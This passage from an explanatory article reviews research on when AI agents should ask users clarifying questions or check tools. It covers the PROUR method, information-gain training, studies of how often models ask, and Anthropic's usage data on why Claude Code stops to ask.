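Its response model may be part of the reason. In the medical game, the language model predicts a yes or no answer for each disease from its typical symptoms. Predicting answers this way resembles assuming that e is close to 0, since real patients often have unusual symptoms or describe them badly. Dong and colleagues also found that the agent's stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

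### Asking the user or checking the world

Sometimes the user doesn't have the missing fact. If the cheapest fare may have sold out, the assistant should check the booking system, however reliable the user's answers are.

PROUR, the agent from Li and colleagues that chooses between the two sources, compares the actions that different readings of the user's goal call for. If the disagreement between readings exceeds 0.25, it asks the user. If the readings mostly agree but the right action is still unclear within each one, with an average entropy above 0.20, it looks for evidence with read-only tools. Otherwise it acts. It checks for disagreement first because what it needs to look up may depend on what the user wants.

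Li and colleagues classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and found that 89.1% concerned facts about the world and 10.9% concerned the user. An assistant that asked the user whenever it was unsure what to do would therefore often ask the wrong source. The proportion may differ elsewhere, since τ-bench's customers have detailed instructions about what they want.

With a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent, these were the average success rates on the retail and airline tasks:

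| | Tasks completed | Questions to the user per task | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | – | – |
| Best earlier method | 23.6% | 2.4 | – |
| PROUR, only asking | 25.2% | 2.0 | – |
| PROUR, only checking | 22.9% | – | 8.5 |
| PROUR | 28.2% | 2.2 | 4.8 |

PROUR also helped a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose success rate rose from 37.1% to 48.2%.

PROUR's thresholds do not depend on stakes. If one of its five readings calls for a different action from the other four, and the model is certain what to do under each reading, the disagreement is already above 0.25 and PROUR asks the user. It does this for both swappable seats and nonrefundable tickets. PROUR also has no response model, so it would ask a user who answers at random as readily as one who never makes a mistake.

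Information gain can still be a useful training signal. The part of PROUR that writes questions builds on *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded a question according to how much the answer raised the probability of the user's true goal. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent that asked no clarifying questions completed 15.4% of τ-bench tasks. Adding a small untrained model that asked 4.2 questions per task lowered this to 14.9%. After training, the same model asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent completed 17.8% of tasks.

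In that experiment, the model could gain information only about the goal of the task, so it had no incentive to ask about irrelevant things such as the user's taste in jokes. The simulated user also had to avoid revealing its goal in reply to vague questions. Otherwise, training would reward vague questions, which real users might not answer so helpfully.

### How often assistants ask

In the tests of changing preferences by Dey and colleagues, current models asked what the user wanted too rarely when the preference was uncertain and too often when it still held. When the preference was uncertain, asking was the main approach in 18% of the models' replies, but people preferred that approach 27% of the time. When the preference still held, the figures were 7% and 2%. Counting replies that checked whether the old preference still applied as well as those that asked what the user wanted, people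 chose one 55% of the time when the preference was uncertain and 4% when it still held.

Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, did worse. Li and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong told it that it could either answer questions about financial tables or ask for clarification. It asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. They then trained it with two rewards, one for asking only when a question was ambiguous and the other for getting replies that made the correct answer more likely. After training, it asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones.

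Only about 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the trained model's requests for clarification would still be unnecessary. Whether that is too many depends on how bad an unnecessary request is compared with a missing one. The training reward treats them as equally bad, but a wrong figure in a tax return is much worse than an extra question.

In the REVOIR experiments, higher reasoning settings did not consistently improve the answers of ordinary agents based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the agents asked for very few clarifications at those settings. The researchers suggest that the models spent the extra effort on writing a better answer instead of considering whether they needed more information.

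Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence from real use. It analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes software. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These were its most common reasons for stopping:

| Reason | Share of stops |
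|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In about half of the stops, the agent was offering a choice or clarifying a request, which mostly concern what the user wants. It also stopped to ask for test results and credentials, which are facts about the world that it could not get for itself. Claude assigned these categories automatically, so they are approximate.

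Experienced users seem to make corrections differently from new users. In the same data, they interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, and were about twice as likely to let it work without approving each action. An agent could therefore rely somewhat more on experienced users to step in, even if it were equally unsure what both groups wanted. In that case, however, REVOIR's formula would give both groups the same chance of a correction.

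Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It is a good sign when an agent asks more on complex tasks, but some complex tasks have clear goals, and even a simple request to delete a file can be dangerously ambiguous. A developer could measure the value of the questions by having the agent act on its best guess in a random sample of low-risk cases where it would normally ask. If the results were just as good, those questions were not worth the interruption.
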